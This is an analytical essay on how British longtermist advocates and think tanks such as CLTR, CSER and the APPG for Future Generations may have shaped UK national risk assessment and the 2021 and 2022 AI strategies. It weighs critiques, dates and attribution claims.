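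Ord's definition, which is close to the one in *Future Proof*, refers more vaguely to destroying humanity's potential. He wanted people to make the world safe first and then reflect at length on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp objected that people can't identify threats to a potential they haven't yet defined. They made an exception for extinction, which people with very different values would agree to avoid, and recommended studying it separately from the question of which futures are best.

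Few people shared the outlook. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that an unpopular view may be correct, but objected that a small group, mostly at a few elite universities and with money from very rich donors, had influence over decisions that affected everyone. Their two British examples were Johnson's mention of Ord and CLTR's work passing researchers' advice to the government.

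Cremer and Kemp also disputed the priority the field gave to AI. Ord had called AI "the most speculative case for a major risk" in his book, yet he ranked it first. Climate change has far more data behind it, but researchers gave it less weight because they couldn't explain as fully how it would kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp thought anyone looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone would "end up writing science fiction". They wanted researchers to ask how much each hazard adds to the overall danger once it interacts with others.

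They criticised *Future Proof* for supporting research on aligned AGI when it could have proposed delaying or stopping AGI, or putting it under democratic control. They noticed that the field was more willing to stop dangerous research in biology than in AI, and *Future Proof* was likewise stricter with biology companies than with AI companies. The criticism goes too far if it means that funding alignment research amounts to recommending AGI, since a government might want that research because it expects companies to build AGI anyway.

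Governments often take emergency powers in a crisis and then keep them, and Cremer and Kemp thought the threat of extinction would be an ideal excuse for this. Their main example was the Cold War, when fear of nuclear war led the United States to adopt enormous secrecy and give the president alone the power to order a launch.

Cremer and Kemp were particularly worried by Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might by default destroy civilisation. Bostrom argued that if this were true, the world might need extremely effective preventive policing and surveillance, and described a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everybody would have to wear. He published the argument in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. Cremer and Kemp feared that someone who wanted a police state would find it useful, though they did not accuse the field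 of wanting one.

*Future Proof* contains nothing like this, and its main institutional proposal, the three lines of defence, would have added checks on how the government handled risk. A milder version of the worry does apply to the advocates. Cremer and Kemp use "securitisation" for moving a subject out of ordinary politics and into national security, where unelected officials decide more of it in secret. The advocates wanted AI in the government's security planning, and they made much of their case in private. None of *Future Proof*'s AI proposals gave the public a say, whereas Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens to deliberate on such policies and approve them before governments adopted them.

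### How the field responded

Cremer described the paper's reception in a post on the EA Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The published text was the 28th version, and more than twenty people had reviewed it, about half chosen as likely sceptics. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication, mainly because they feared offending the field's funders. Many others thanked them in private but would not say so publicly.

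This is one side's account, and it names none of the people who tried to stop the paper. Cremer said she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, and several funders replied under the post that they were not. One wrote that he would not hold the criticism against the two or their institutions in any decision, and the head of EA Funds offered to pay for critiques. Will MacAskill, a leading longtermist philosopher, apologised for what they had been through and made a similar offer. These assurances have some value, but they came only after publication. A researcher at an institute that depended on a few donors might reasonably have been frightened beforehand. Cremer and Kemp republished the paper in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

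Other readers thought the paper was not very good. A commenter called Rubi found it "poorly argued" because it tried to cover too much and ignored obvious replies. According to Cremer and Kemp, Ó hÉigeartaigh had made similar criticisms of a draft and called it polemical. They replied that they had meant to list open questions, and that nobody expected the field's more orthodox papers to rebut every possible objection.

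Several commenters thought the authors had been unfair to Bostrom, who had presented the vulnerable world as a hypothesis and discussed how a despot might misuse mass surveillance. The authors replied that what mattered was how readers would take the idea, and that he had promoted it to a wide audience. I think both points are right. Bostrom did not recommend building such a surveillance system now, but an official who read only the box of policy implications could easily miss the conditions he attached.

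The hardest question for Cremer and Kemp was about their preferred alternative. One commenter asked how the United States, China and Russia would all give up a technology with great economic and military value unless a global authority forced them to, which is the kind of power the paper warns against. Cremer and Kemp had pointed to the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research without a world government. The treaty shows that states can sometimes agree to stop, but AI was already worth much more to them than weather control had ever been.

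## Whether the advocates changed how government assesses extreme risks

In October 2021 Brian and Hilton claimed that the APPG for Future Generations had brought about a government review of how officials assess national risks. They gave dates, evidence and percentage estimates of their own share of the credit. Hilton scored the change again in December 2025. This claim gives outsiders more to check than any other claim of influence by the advocates.

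The claim is about risk in general, but it matters for AI because officials' method for the 2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) left almost no room to consider advanced AI.

### How officials rated risks in 2019

*Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* (2023), submitted to the Covid inquiry by the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from October 2020, describes how the government assessed risks. The Cabinet Office first asked departments to name risks in their own areas. A risk qualified if it met the legal definition of an emergency, could cause significant harm and could credibly occur within two years. The responsible department then wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that planners could reasonably expect. It scored the scenario for likelihood and for seven kinds of harm, including deaths and economic damage, on scales that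 stopped at 5.

Human-level AI failed the two-year test, since hardly anyone in 2019 expected it by 2021. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told the Lords committee on risk about two more obstacles. Officials left out any risk they thought less likely than 1 in 100,000, which forced them to guess the likelihood of events that nobody could estimate. The scale for deaths also stopped at 5, which meant more than 1,000 deaths, so it did not distinguish between the largest disasters. Each step covered about five times as many deaths as the one below it, and Hilton calculated that Covid would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued. By the same pattern, a disaster that killed a tenth of the British population would score 10, but on the real scale it would score 5, the same as one that killed 1,500 people.

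### What the APPG did

The APPG for Future Generations had 23 members when Hilton and Baylon took over in March 2019 and 108 by June 2021. Its first success came in spring 2020, when the House of Lords was choosing subjects for its temporary committees. Martin Rees, supported by 16 other members of the group, asked for a committee on how the country prepares for future risks. The Lords agreed, and it became one of three such committees that year. The group wrote that nobody else was calling for an inquiry into risk in general, because everyone was concentrating on the pandemic.

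This part of the claim is fairly strong. Hilton told the committee that he had worked for Rees on getting it set up. Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records that a minister later described the committee's report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Rees. It is harder to know how much the APPG's staff added, since Rees had been writing about such risks for years and could have proposed a committee without them. But he had co-founded CSER, so the case for crediting the wider network with the committee is stronger than the case for crediting the APPG.

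On 12 November 2020, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published Hilton and Baylon's *Risk management in the UK*. The paper recommended including unlikely and emerging risks in the National Security Risk Assessment, and replacing reasonable worst-case scenarios with pairs of scenarios showing a disaster before and after the government's precautions. It also proposed letting an independent body review the whole assessment and appointing a Chief Risk Officer, which *Future Proof* later recommended too.

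The government seemed to respond quickly. That same month, Cabinet Office staff emailed the APPG about a "National Risk Assessment methodology review" and promised to be in touch. People from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat attended the paper's online launch in February 2021. On 16 March the government promised in the Integrated Review "to review our approach to risk assessment". Brian and Hilton understood that someone had sent the paper to John Bew, the review's lead author. The Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton and said his work had contributed to the Integrated Review.

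The letter is the best evidence the APPG has, because it came from a senior official. But officials thank many people, and a contribution to a long document could be small. Brian and Hilton do not report that the letter credited him with the promise.

### How Hilton scored the result

Hilton's 2025 retrospective explains the two percentages he used. Attribution is an organisation's share of all the meaningful work outsiders did to bring about a policy change, so all the organisations' shares add up to 100%. The counterfactual score is the chance that the change would not have happened without that organisation. These scores can add up to far more than 100%, because if ten groups each took a step the change depended on, each could claim 100%.

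| Scored in | Policy change | Attribution | Counterfactual | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Promise to review risk assessment | 85% | 67% | High |
| December 2025 | That promise and the Lords committee together | 50% | 67% | Medium, with a question mark |

In 2021 Brian and Hilton knew of only one other publication that had suggested a review, and they acknowledged help from CLTR. On that basis they credited the APPG with 85% of the work done by outsiders. If officials did nine-tenths of all the work behind the review, the APPG's share of the total would be 8.5%.

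The counterfactual score of 67% means a one in three chance that the review would have happened anyway. Before writing the paper, the APPG would have put that chance below 10%. Brian and Hilton raised it because "the ease of success here" might mean that they had proposed what officials already planned. This moved the odds from 1:9 or less to about 1:2, so they must have thought an easy success at least four and a half times as likely if officials already had such a plan as if they did not. The adjustment was candid, but nobody can check whether it was the right size.

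Hilton lowered the attribution figure in 2025 because others, including CLTR, had worked to get the government to adopt the recommendations. The two attribution figures are not strictly comparable, since the later one also covers the committee. He lowered the importance estimate because the changes were smaller than he had hoped.

### What each success cost

Brian and Hilton estimated that the APPG achieved one major policy success for every £35,000 it spent. They counted three successes: the Lords committee, the promise to review risk assessment and a Scottish government plan for a Future Generations Commissioner. The APPG spent £38,000 in the fifteen months to May 2020 and £63,500 in the next thirteen, or about £33,800 per success, which is close to their estimate. This assumes that all three successes were complete and entirely due to the APPG. Treating any of them as partial, or as partly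 due to others, would raise the cost per success.

| Way of counting | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| Three successes, as the APPG counted them | £33,800 |
| Weighted by the chance that each would not have happened otherwise (2.29 successes) | £44,300 |
| Including the higher pay that staff gave up in the first fifteen months | £47,800 |
| Weighted by Hilton's 2025 attribution scores (1.45 successes) | £70,000 |

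Even £70,000 is less than the £94,000 a year Ord budgeted for the head of a three-person AI unit. But the calculation omits CLTR's budget, Rees's time and CSER's support, and Hilton now gives half the credit for the committee and the review to outsiders other than the APPG. The Scottish success also looks weaker, because Scotland still had no commissioner by December 2025 and Hilton had cut the APPG's share of the credit for the plan from 95% to 45%.

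The scores cannot show why officials ordered the review, because Brian and Hilton did not report asking them. For outside opinion they surveyed their own contacts, all of whom said the group had helped their work, but the published percentages are consistent with a survey of only eleven people. The APPG's choice of targets also flatters its record, because a group that picks policies officials already like will have a good record whether or not its work makes a difference. Brian and Hilton's main advice to other campaigners was to push on "doors that will open if pushed". They added that there was no point in pushing for things that would happen anyway, but it is hard to tell the two apart from outside government.

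### Whether officials had already planned the review

The dates support the sceptics. Brian and Hilton wrote that in June 2021 the government commissioned research on its method from the Royal Academy of Engineering, but the Academy's *Building resilience* gives the date as January 2021. Officials had therefore hired an outside reviewer before the APPG launched its paper, and the promise in the Integrated Review described work already under way. The paper's publication in November, or earlier conversations, could still have been a cause. If Cabinet Office staff sent their email in response to the published paper, they did so within eighteen days.

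There were other reasons for a review. Hargreaves told the inquiry that officials reviewed the method before each edition, though this review was evidently bigger than usual, since they delayed the edition from 2021 to 2022 to finish it. The criticisms were also old. In 2012 the Blackett Review, a study of unlikely but severe risks, had urged the Cabinet Office to let outside experts scrutinise the assessment and to consider how risks might combine. The government had also published an estimate of up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease, and Covid-19 gave it reason to review its method without any advocacy.

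Some of the paper's ideas may have come from inside government. Hilton and Baylon had interviewed a dozen current and former civil servants, mostly before the pandemic, so officials who later agreed with the paper may have been agreeing with ideas that came from their own colleagues.

Hilton's counterfactual score should probably be lower for the review alone. Suppose an outside commission as early as January was twice as likely if officials had already decided on a review than if they had not. Then, by the reasoning Brian and Hilton applied to their easy success, the chance that the review would have happened anyway rises from a third to a half.

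The advocates can reasonably reply that the Lords committee may have prompted the review. The Lords appointed the committee on 15 October 2020, a month before the email. According to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), its first witness, on 25 November, was Hargreaves, who had just taken over the secretariat. A new director about to face peers' questions about the NSRA had a strong reason to get it reviewed. No published document shows that this was his motive, but the dates fit this explanation much better than they fit the launch in February.

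### The Lords committee

Some members of the network sat on the committee, and others gave evidence to it. Rees and Des Browne, who supported CLTR, were among its twelve members. Ord, CSER and Hilton sent written evidence, and Cassidy Nelson of FHI and Oliver Letwin, another CLTR supporter, gave evidence in person. They were a small minority of those who gave evidence. The committee received 99 written submissions and questioned 85 witnesses, including engineers, insurers, military officers and charities.

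Ord used his evidence to ask for the "three lines of defence". He also told the committee that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that about twenty people were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. The donations could have saved the government some money, but private donors would then have been helping to pay for bodies that ran and audited the government's own risk management. That would have given critics of the network's access a much stronger case.

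The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee agreed with much of what the advocates said about the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, the committee's 2021 report, found that the NSRA neglected long-term and interconnected risks and was biased against unlikely but severe ones. The committee also thought the government kept far too much of its risk planning secret, and wanted independent audits every year.

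The committee was less interested in human extinction. CSER had asked it to pay special attention to global catastrophes and existential risks, but it chose a much wider definition of extreme risk, which included events that seriously damage a single region. It took evidence on AI, but none of the eleven boxed case studies and explanations in its report is about AI. Their subjects include climate change, solar storms, volcanic ash and the near-collapse of a dam in Derbyshire.

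The committee had more access to the NSRA than the APPG ever did. Members read a restricted version and spoke privately about possible changes with Penny Mordaunt, then the responsible minister, and her successor, Michael Ellis. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, also argued for a longer view, telling the committee in public that "if you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer".

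In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report. When the Lords debated it in January 2023, Cabinet Office minister Lucy Neville-Rolfe said the government had accepted nearly all the recommendations in whole or in part. But the government had decided against the new office for preparedness and resilience that the committee wanted.

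Clement-Jones (2023), in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, welcomed much of the government's plan but doubted that the new head of resilience would have any "teeth" against departments. He had joined the committee hoping it would grapple with risks from technologies such as AI, and he cited William MacAskill's longtermist book *What We Owe the Future* in his speech. He asked twice why officials would not look more than five years ahead. Neville-Rolfe confirmed that five years was the main focus and offered to discuss it with him later.

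She also said that the committee's recommendations and the Royal Academy of Engineering's review had influenced the new NSRA, which is the nearest thing to an official statement of who deserves the credit. The advocates can fairly claim a share of the committee's influence because they helped to create it, but they have no visible claim to the academy's.

### What changed, and who had asked for it

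The UK Government listed the changes to the NSRA in its Resilience Framework of December 2022. Under the new method, officials would assess risks over a longer period, use several scenarios, account for chronic risks and the links between risks, and seek more outside challenge. They used this method for the 2022 edition. The table compares what Hilton and Baylon recommended in 2020 with what the academy recommended the next year.

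| Change | Hilton and Baylon | Royal Academy of Engineering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More outside experts | Yes | Yes | Adopted, according to ministers |
| Several scenarios for each risk | In a different form | Yes | Adopted |
| A separate process for chronic risks | No | Yes | Adopted |
| Study of the links between risks | Not a recommendation | Yes | Adopted, at least in principle |
| Inclusion of very unlikely risks | Yes | Only less weight on likelihood | Still missing from the public register |
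| A Chief Risk Officer | Yes | No | A Head of Resilience without legal powers |

The government mostly adopted changes that the academy also wanted. It did least about the Chief Risk Officer and very unlikely risks, which were more distinctively the advocates' concerns. This is evidence against the APPG as the source of the ideas, since the government should then have adopted some that only the advocates had proposed. It is weaker evidence against the APPG as a source of pressure, because pressure can make officials act sooner even if they follow the academy's advice.

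The longer horizon was partly a return to an older practice. Until 2019, officials produced one assessment of domestic emergencies, which looked five years ahead, and another of national security, which looked twenty years ahead. They then merged the two and adopted a two-year horizon. Hilton says the new assessment covers some risks over five years, an improvement he had asked for, but this only restores the horizon of the old domestic assessment.

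The NSRA is classified, so it is also hard to know how much outside challenge the new process involves. Neville-Rolfe and Hargreaves both reported a lot of outside challenge for the 2022 edition. In 2025 Hilton found no evidence that the government had kept its later promise to open the process to outside experts. In July that year, ministers made a new commitment to outside scrutiny and to teams that look for flaws in the government's plans.

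### The resilience strategy

The advocates hoped for more from the national resilience strategy. Mordaunt launched its call for evidence in 2021 with a speech that, according to Brian and Hilton, mentioned CSER and FHI and "cribs central themes from Future Proof". Brian and Hilton were nevertheless "sceptical" of their own influence and scored the APPG's role as unclear and probably small. The speech shows that Mordaunt, or whoever wrote it, knew of the two institutes. That is an achievement for the advocates, but it doesn't show that they influenced the strategy itself.

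In their 2022 paper on the strategy, Ord and colleagues asked the government to make extreme risks central to it. They argued that this would give Britain the credibility to lead other countries in preparing for the worst threats, and that there might never be a better time. In the finished Resilience Framework, the government promised the Head of Resilience and a new team for long-term planning, but little of this was specific to global catastrophes. CLTR called the framework "a promising step" but said there was more to do, and it still wanted an international forum on extreme global risks. CLTR had an interest in being polite to officials and in claiming success, so its disappointment is good evidence that the advocates did not get what they wanted.

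The government created the new long-term team by splitting the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in July 2022. The split looks like a possible success for Ord, who had wanted someone in charge of extreme risks whom short-term emergencies would not distract, but officials had enough reasons of their own to make it. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 22 June 2023* (2023) records Hargreaves saying that crises had always pulled staff away from planning. He said a terrorist attack, Brexit, Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine had all strained the system, and that several earlier reviews had considered a split but decided against it.

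### Whether the government's risk lists now include advanced AI

The government now publishes two lists of risks. The National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods and terrorist attacks. The Chronic Risks Analysis covers slower problems that wear down the economy, security or daily life. In December 2025, Hilton found that the register still left out AI risk, along with other unlikely disasters such as a supervolcano eruption, but that the Chronic Risks Analysis discussed AI. The register's 2023 edition had briefly mentioned AI as a chronic risk, giving disinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples.

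Neville-Rolfe had used the same category when she told the Lords that AI, like climate change, needed a different kind of response from floods or terrorism. The category suits many of the dangers of AI, such as unemployment and the concentration of power, but not the advocates' greatest fear, a sudden and irreversible loss of control. That would be an acute risk, and officials would have to write a scenario for it and estimate its likelihood over the next few years. Hilton thinks the classified assessment may include risks that the public register omits, and points out that the government acts as if the risk were real by funding AI safety research.

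The advocates may have had their clearest chance to influence a text with the chronic list, because CLTR commented on the Cabinet Office's drafts, though probably only after 2022. The academy had also recommended a separate process for chronic risks, so the advocates cannot claim credit for the idea of the list.

### A campaign in the open

In contrast to private briefings, ControlAI, a non-profit that wants binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, asks MPs and peers to support its position publicly. By February 2026 more than 100 had done so. That is close to the APPG's 108 members in 2021, but those members had expressed an interest in future generations and did not necessarily have an opinion about AI. Thirteen parliamentarians usually attended the APPG's events, and Brian and Hilton counted seven MPs and at least four peers as keen. ControlAI's supporters have taken a position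 on AI, and constituents can hold the MPs among them to it.

Anyone can check the size of ControlAI's support, while the APPG's best evidence is an email and a letter. But a government strategy included a sentence that matched what the APPG had asked for four months earlier, whereas ControlAI's supporters had not obtained their law by February 2026. ControlAI was asking for much more, since an Act of Parliament is harder to get than a review of a method. It also began after ChatGPT had made AI a subject that politicians had to discuss, so some of its supporters might have reached the same view without it. Their public support therefore doesn't show whether the campaign changed their minds.

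## Whether the advocates shaped the government's AI strategies

In 2019 Sam Hilton thought a government should start its response to dangerous AI by acknowledging the risk. The UK government did so in September 2021, when it declared in its National AI Strategy that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Sixteen weeks earlier, *Future Proof*, a report by Ord and colleagues, had offered a roadmap for including extreme risks in the government's "upcoming AI strategy". Some supporters concluded that the report had caused the passage.

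### The passage on AGI

The strategy runs to more than 60 pages, most of them about growth, including skills, data, computing, investment and business use of AI. In their foreword, the ministers Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries promised the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world and did not mention AGI. The sentence about taking AGI seriously is on page 60, in the last section of the last main chapter.

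That section has four paragraphs and a little over 300 words. Only the first paragraph mentions AGI, in one 27-word sentence. The second is mostly about dangers that already existed, such as deepfakes and attacks on critical infrastructure.

The third paragraph contains the promises closest to what the advocates wanted. The Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI safety and risks, including an evaluation of the technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure. The government would also take "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI". The fourth paragraph covers related work elsewhere in government. The resilience strategy would review emerging technologies, the Ministry of Defence would explain how it developed and used AI, and central government would work with the security agencies to consider AI as a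 top-level security issue.

AGI also comes up much earlier, on page 17, where officials noted that since the 1950s the promised breakthroughs had always stayed about twenty years away, and granted that AGI might seem like science fiction. But they wrote that concern about AI safety was not confined to the fringes of the field, and that it was critical to "take seriously the possibility of AGI". The government's first concern would still be the economic and social effects of existing systems.

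The summary table near the front lists 39 actions, two of which deal with long-term safety. The government would set up "horizon scanning functions" within six months to make itself more aware of AI safety. Over a year or more, it would also work with defence, national security and leading researchers to find out how the public sector could "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". Neither action had a budget. The longer list on page 61 omits horizon scanning, and its version of the second action covers how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks but doesn't mention advancing AI. The lists probably differ because several people worked on the text, or because somebody changed one late and forgot the other.

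The declaration about AGI committed the government to very little by itself, but officials can cite the published statement when they ask for more staff to work on AI safety.

### Who claimed the credit

The claim that *Future Proof* influenced the government comes from an online discussion among effective altruists, where someone had asked for concrete examples of work that had reduced existential risk. One participant replied that *Future Proof* had "influenced UK government policy at the highest levels", citing the AGI passage as the example but no further evidence, such as a meeting or a remark by an official. The participant had seen a report about extreme risks from AI, then a strategy that mentioned them, and inferred that the first had led to the second. Because the discussion asked for successes, nobody had much reason to look for other causes.

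No official who worked on the strategy seems to have explained publicly where the passage came from. The closest thing to a first-hand account from the advocates is a statement that the Future of Humanity Institute posted as *Toby Ord and CSER's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh have released a joint statement*. In it, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh commended the government for recognising its responsibility to anticipate long-term risks, asked it to fund its commitments in the coming Spending Review, and offered their help. They did not say that they had already helped, or mention *Future Proof*.

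A few months later, the same two people and Angus Mercer wrote a joint paper on the resilience strategy. Ord and his colleagues noted that the government had affirmed "for the first time" that it took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. They listed this as encouraging progress, again without claiming credit for it.

The advocates may have been modest about their influence out of tact. A minister who has just published a strategy does not want to read that a think tank wrote part of it, and officials may stop consulting advisers who boast. But in 2022 some of the same people said openly that the Defence AI Strategy reflected their recommendations.

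The charity Founders Pledge had a stronger reason to credit CLTR with the AGI passage, because it was recommending CLTR to donors. Its list of policy changes to which CLTR contributed includes the Defence AI Strategy, the 2023 biological security strategy and changes to the national risk assessment, but not the National AI Strategy. The list may be incomplete, but a G7 government taking AGI seriously would have been about the most impressive item to show donors worried about AI, so the omission counts somewhat against the claim.

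### Comparing the two texts

None of the AI proposals in *Future Proof* asked for a government statement about AGI, the most famous effect attributed to the report. The proposals instead resemble the less famous promises two paragraphs after that statement.

| Subject | What Ord and colleagues asked for | What the government promised |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress | A monitoring team and research grants, at £600,000 a year | More precise and timely monitoring; horizon scanning within six months |
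| Technical expertise | A scheme to place AI experts in government, new technical posts and training for officials, at £1.5 million a year | An evaluation of the expertise in government |
| Computing | Free or cheap computing, partly for safety research, at £35 million a year | An evaluation of the value of research infrastructure; a separate review of the country's computing needs |
| Safety research | More money, with no sum attached | Support through the emphasis on AI theory in a national research programme |
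| Nuclear command, autonomous weapons, stress-testing | Three separate proposals | Nothing specific; the Ministry of Defence would publish its approach |

Four subjects appear in both *Future Proof* and the strategy, but in each case the advocates asked for people or money and the government promised to monitor, evaluate or support. The strategy might well look like this even if its drafters had read *Future Proof* and liked it, because officials often answer a request for money with a review, especially shortly before a Spending Review, when they cannot promise funds that the Treasury has not agreed. It might also look like this if they had not read it, because governments generally promise to monitor and evaluate new technologies.

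The more telling resemblance is that the strategy evaluates research infrastructure as part of assessing long-term risks. An evaluation like this would fit more naturally in the chapter on economic growth, which does have a review of computing needs for innovation and commercial use. Ord and colleagues had connected the two subjects, arguing that academics needed cheap computing partly so that they could do safety research. An official who had heard this argument would have had a reason to put research infrastructure in the safety section, and it is hard to think of a reason for an official who had not.

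The vocabulary is weaker evidence of influence. On page 18, officials mentioned "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI". "Extreme risks" is *Future Proof*'s own term, but it is also ordinary English. "Non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" is closer to the language AI safety researchers use among themselves than to that of *Future Proof*, which generally referred to human-level AI and human values.

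A link on page 17 is a better clue. It leads to a 2016 MIT Technology Review article by Allan Dafoe, who later founded GovAI, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They were answering Oren Etzioni's argument, which Bostrom also disputed, that superhuman AI was no threat. Somebody working on the strategy therefore knew this debate and chose to cite the advocates' side. But the article was five years old and free to read, so citing it did not require contact with GovAI or CLTR.

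### Where else the ideas could have come from

The government credited the strategy to the AI Council, a group of experts from industry, universities and the public sector that had advised it since 2019. In January 2021 the council published a roadmap with sixteen recommendations, chiefly that the government should produce a national strategy. techUK's *AI Council publish AI Roadmap report* lists the roadmap's four parts as research; skills and diversity; data, infrastructure and public trust; and adoption across the economy. These are close to the subjects of the finished strategy. A commentary from the University of Birmingham (2021) traced the strategy back further, to a 2017 report on how to grow the AI industry, and called it "reassuringly familiar".

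The council's minutes also show that work on the strategy had begun by March 2021. On 11 March, the official in charge of the strategy shared its emerging vision and priorities with members (AI Council, 2021). At the same meeting, an economist from the Office for AI presented ways of measuring Britain's strength in AI. *Future Proof* called for tracking how fast AI is advancing, which is a different task but needs some of the same data. On 18 May, two weeks before *Future Proof* came out, the council discussed the strategy's emerging themes.

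Horizon scanning even more clearly originated outside the network. At the May meeting Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, described the government's plans, announced in the Integrated Review, for new teams to anticipate developments in science and technology. Slides from the AI Council also list scanning the horizon for new AI technologies among its aims. The AI strategy extended an existing plan to cover AI safety.

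Officials were also already working on the dangers of AI. In September 2020 they presented the AI Council with a method for assessing AI technologies that could have both civilian and harmful uses, and invited members to join a steering group on the subject (AI Council 2020). The strategy mentions such "dual-use threats" in the same sentence as the extreme risks from AGI.

This explains much of the strategy, but not the passage about AGI. The minutes of the three 2021 meetings do not mention AGI. On 9 September, less than two weeks before publication, the AI Council heard about the strategy's three pillars and their actions, and the minutes record a discussion of timing, funding and regional benefits. Minutes are short and leave things out, so members may have discussed AGI, but there is no evidence that the council asked for the passage.

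Still, some of its members could have. Lila Ibrahim joined in March 2021 from DeepMind, a company whose purpose was to build AGI and whose founders had talked about AGI's dangers for years. A sentence showing that the government took AGI seriously would have suited both DeepMind and CLTR.

The final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2021, is another possible source. It recommended a national computing resource for researchers and new ways of bringing technologists into government, both of which resemble requests in *Future Proof*. British officials were following American policy closely and had recently agreed to cooperate with the United States on AI research. Ord and colleagues also cited the commission's report. Some of the overlap between *Future Proof* and the strategy may exist because both drew on it.

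The closest match to the strategy on monitoring, in both wording and purpose, is a paper that Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published in late August 2021. They argued that governments should build the capacity to measure and monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. The strategy came out less than four weeks later, so officials had probably finished most of the text by then, though they could have seen a draft of the paper or talked to Whittlestone earlier. Whittlestone had also worked on the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, so if officials got the idea from the paper, they still got it from one of the advocates.

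The remaining possibility is that people inside government already believed it. Dominic Cummings had pushed for work on AGI in Number 10 until he left in November 2020. By his own account he failed, but he had recruited people who stayed. Logan Graham represented Number 10's data science team at all three of the 2021 council meetings. He was a special adviser to the Prime Minister from July 2020 until July 2022, then went to Anthropic, where he built a team that tests whether advanced models threaten national security. His later career suggests that he cared about the subject, but it does not show what he thought in 2021 or whether he helped draft the strategy.

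Penny Mordaunt is a second example. In her speech on the resilience strategy that July, two months before the AI strategy came out, she urged people in government to follow the Oxford institute's work on "the prospects of humanity against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters". The speech shows that one minister connected AI with the fate of humanity, and that she got the connection from FHI. Ministers normally circulate such strategies to colleagues for agreement before publishing them, so her department would have had a chance to comment on the AI strategy.

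People whose concerns did not include extinction risk also lobbied the government. A different parliamentary group, the APPG AI, held three meetings between June and September 2021 on what the strategy should contain, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Policy Regulation* (2023). Over 400 people answered the AI Council's survey.

The network's ideas probably influenced the AGI passage. The vocabulary, the link to Dafoe's article and the odd place of research infrastructure all point to AI safety researchers, most of whom in Britain worked for or with the five organisations. It is much less clear that *Future Proof* was responsible, because the same ideas could have come from Ord's book, a private briefing, a DeepMind executive or an adviser in Number 10 who had held them for years. This uncertainty matters most to CLTR and its funders, since it is still fairly safe to conclude that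 longtermist thinking reached the government.

### The Defence AI Strategy

The evidence of influence is better for the Ministry of Defence's Defence AI Strategy, published in June 2022. A week later, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote in *The UK Defence AI Strategy* that they had been given "the opportunity to give feedback on elements of earlier drafts". They had also been working with the ministry on the institutions and practices it would need to reduce the risks of military AI. Nobody has shown that advocates had similar access to the drafting of the National AI Strategy.

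The response has seven authors: Whittlestone of CLTR, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and five people from CSER. They welcomed four groups of commitments that "reflect our recommendations":

- to consider "extreme and even existential risks" from AI
- to use AI responsibly, with rigorous processes for checking that it is safe
- to promote a common vision of responsible use internationally, including by talking to potential adversaries
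- to develop new ways of testing AI systems and verifying what they do

The ministry would probably have made most of these commitments anyway. The US defence department had adopted ethical principles for military AI in February 2020, and NATO agreed its own in October 2021. The ministry planned to fight alongside these allies, so it could hardly have published a strategy without similar principles. Members of the AI Council had also been advising the ministry since at least May 2021, and the ministry had consulted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and an ethics advisory panel.

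Existential risk is different, since defence ministries seldom write about it. The ministry promises to "maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats", then adds a reference to risks as grave as existential ones. The quoted words also appear in the AGI section of the earlier National AI Strategy, so evidently either the ministry copied them or both documents drew on the same source. The addition about existential risks therefore most needs explaining, because the National AI Strategy does not include it in that passage.

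The advocates are the most likely source of that addition. They had seen drafts and used the phrase constantly, which few of the ministry's other advisers did. This is a guess, though, because nobody outside knows what the draft said before the advocates commented. Officials may have written the words themselves and sent them to the researchers because they were about existential risk.

Whittlestone and colleagues were also open about what the strategy lacked. They wanted the ministry to:

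- explain how it would change its existing safety rules for AI, and when it would decide that the risks outweighed the benefits
- recruit people with expertise in AI ethics and safety as well as technical skills
- consider the "three lines" model of risk management, which Ord had proposed for the whole government
- set up an advisory panel on extreme risks from military AI, which they offered to support

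The last two proposals were the most distinctive to the advocates, and both called for institutions that would have cost money or limited what officials could do. As with the national risk assessment, the government was more willing to adopt the advocates' language than to create the bodies they wanted.

Founders Pledge wrote that CLTR provided input on the strategy, "with many of CLTR's recommendations adopted". This goes beyond what Whittlestone and colleagues wrote in two ways. They said that commitments "reflect" recommendations, and such commitments may have had other causes, whereas "adopted" implies that the government acted on the recommendations. Founders Pledge also attributed to CLTR the recommendations of seven people, only one of whom worked there. It was advising donors on whether to give money to CLTR, so it had a reason to credit one organisation with the work of three, though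 it may just have summarised carelessly.

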